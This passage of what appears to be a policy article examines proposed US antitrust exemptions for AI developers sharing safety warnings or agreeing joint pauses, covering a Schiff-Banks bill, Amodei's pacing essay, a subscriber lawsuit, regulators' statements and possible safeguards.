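The warning about hospital networks would almost certainly qualify. The three-month delay might also qualify if the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and what they planned to restrict.

The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls on its use. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had made it in good faith.

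The exclusive-purpose requirement could make the exemption unreliable for efforts to stop distillation, one of the bill's main targets. A developer that stops a Chinese laboratory from copying its model protects both national security and its own sales. A strict judge might find that protecting sales was a substantial part of the purpose, and a company's lawyers would have to warn it of that risk before it contacted a rival.

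The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information, but its exemption for delays has no such list. Companies that fixed prices during a delay would still struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose. Even so, the omission seems careless, because a joint delay is much more likely to raise prices than a shared warning is. It would be easy to apply the same exclusions to both exemptions.

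The companies would also have to notify the Justice Department, but they would not have to wait for its approval. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so a customer or a smaller competitor might not learn that the leading companies had agreed to wait. A Just Security article considers it highly unlikely that companies could abuse the bill, but the article's writers helped develop the proposal.

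Congress may not need to pass the bill separately. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

### Amodei's proposal and a lawsuit within a week

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was improving faster than safety research, partly because developers now use AI to build better AI. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits. Eventually, other countries, including China, would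 join.

According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety tests before anyone developed it further. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government help, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

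Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman also said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But he didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

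Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs rely mostly on the replies of 12 September and on a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories asked the government to support a global slowdown. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own.

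The public evidence for an agreement looks thin. Courts require more than proof that competitors said similar things, and Musk's reply that "Dario is right" isn't a promise to delay anything. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The case would be much stronger if private messages showed the companies agreeing on dates or limits. Even a weak case can be expensive, though, and the speed of this one shows that company lawyers have some reason to worry.

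### What the antitrust authorities have said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave his personal opinion three days after Amodei's essay. He didn't name Anthropic, but said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought such companies wanted barriers against new competitors. In August, he had called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and cited almost weekly releases as evidence, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). So he would probably see fewer releases as a loss. But he doesn't oppose all guidance, since he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

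Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official now in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance in September. Former officials Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

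These statements are reassuring about sharing warnings and perhaps about joint tests, but none includes a promise to tolerate an agreed slowdown. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement on cybersecurity also leaves open whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The companies' requests seem to have been broader than Amodei's. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

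### Would agreed limits reduce the danger?

The limits and checkpoints in Amodei's proposal would restrict competition because they could keep a better product off the market. A court willing to weigh their benefits would ask whether they reduced the danger. Suppose developers agreed to limit the computing power used for training, but one of them built a better hacking model without exceeding the limit. The agreement would have left customers worse off while doing very little to protect hospitals from hacking.

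If a developer's competitors decide whether its model has passed a checkpoint, they can veto its next product. An independent body would be much safer, provided that a developer outside the original group could use it on the same terms.

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

One argument for an exemption is that legal risk can deter companies from warning rivals about dangers. A researcher who warns a rival usually earns the company nothing. If the call had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a lawsuit that costs $50 million, its expected cost would be $50,000. A cautious lawyer may well advise against it, even if the company would probably win. The public would then lose a warning that might have protected thousands of hospitals.

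Before collaborating, companies can ask the Justice Department to review their proposal or the FTC for an advisory opinion, but either often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that register joint research by guaranteeing that courts judge the research under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. But Felstead points out that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to pause.

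Cybersecurity offers a precedent for acting sooner. In December 2015, Congress followed the agencies' 2014 statement with an exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption may not have changed much of what was legal, but it made the law clearer and applied to private lawsuits, which an agency statement can't prevent.

Critics answer that an antitrust exemption could protect a cartel. If four developers each spent $1 billion a month on training new models, a six-month pause would save each of them $6 billion while subscribers kept paying. The developers might be sincere about safety and still benefit financially. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that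 the plan for embedded evaluators reflects a similar strategy, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the government imposes it on competitors that haven't.

A pause that binds only today's leading developers is less useful to a cartel than these critics suggest, because other developers can catch up. It is also less useful for safety for the same reason. The danger to competition is greatest when the leaders can bind outsiders too, through a law or control of something outsiders need, such as computing power.

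Developers can also use fear of antitrust as an excuse. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the joint evaluation both went ahead without an exemption, and OpenAI says its recent talks didn't need one. A developer afraid to warn a rival about a weakness can tell a government agency, accept Woodward's offer of a meeting, or publish the warning once it is safe. A developer that has tried none of these can't convincingly blame antitrust for its silence, and no antitrust rule prevents it from delaying its own model.

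Fear of antitrust liability is a much more credible reason for not agreeing to a joint pause than for not sharing warnings. *Professional Engineers* is still good law, and no official has offered to overlook such an agreement. Clear guidance from the agencies, with a narrow exemption to deter private lawsuits, might be enough for sharing warnings. A joint pause needs an act of Congress and much stricter conditions.

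### What safeguards would achieve

Limiting the information developers exchange would make collusion harder and protect trade secrets. They could tell each other which requests defeat their safeguards, but not their planned prices, release dates or training methods. These limits work well for warnings, but not for a pause, because companies have to discuss their plans in order to delay them. A go-between could help by collecting each company's plans and telling the others only whether that company had paused.

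Government supervision is the most important safeguard for a pause, but its value depends on what officials have to do. Under the Schiff and Banks bill, they would receive a notice and could then go to court. The Defense Production Act is stricter. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under federal supervision, but only if, among other conditions, the attorney general finds that they couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose with less harm to competition. Congress could require the same finding for AI. Officials would then have to ask whether a delay of two weeks would be enough, rather than three months, or whether one company could fix the problem alone. Emergencies would need a shorter procedure, perhaps one that allowed a pause of a few days while officials decided.

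An expiry date would stop a temporary pause from continuing just because it suits the developers. If the three-month pause ended automatically unless officials renewed it, the developers would have to keep producing evidence of danger to extend it. Publishing the existence and length of the pause would let customers and smaller competitors object, while officials kept the details of the weakness secret. The developers could also promise to spend what they saved on fixing the weakness, which would remove much of the profit from waiting.

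None of these safeguards would make a pause effective if an important competitor refused to join. A law requiring every developer to stop at a specified danger would avoid that problem and most of the antitrust problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei moved further in this direction in a second essay on 30 November, proposing legislation that includes a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" in September, so he seems unlikely to sign such a law soon. Even if Congress granted an exemption, it would apply only to American law. The European Commission could still investigate an agreement that delayed products in Europe, as it did with the carmakers.
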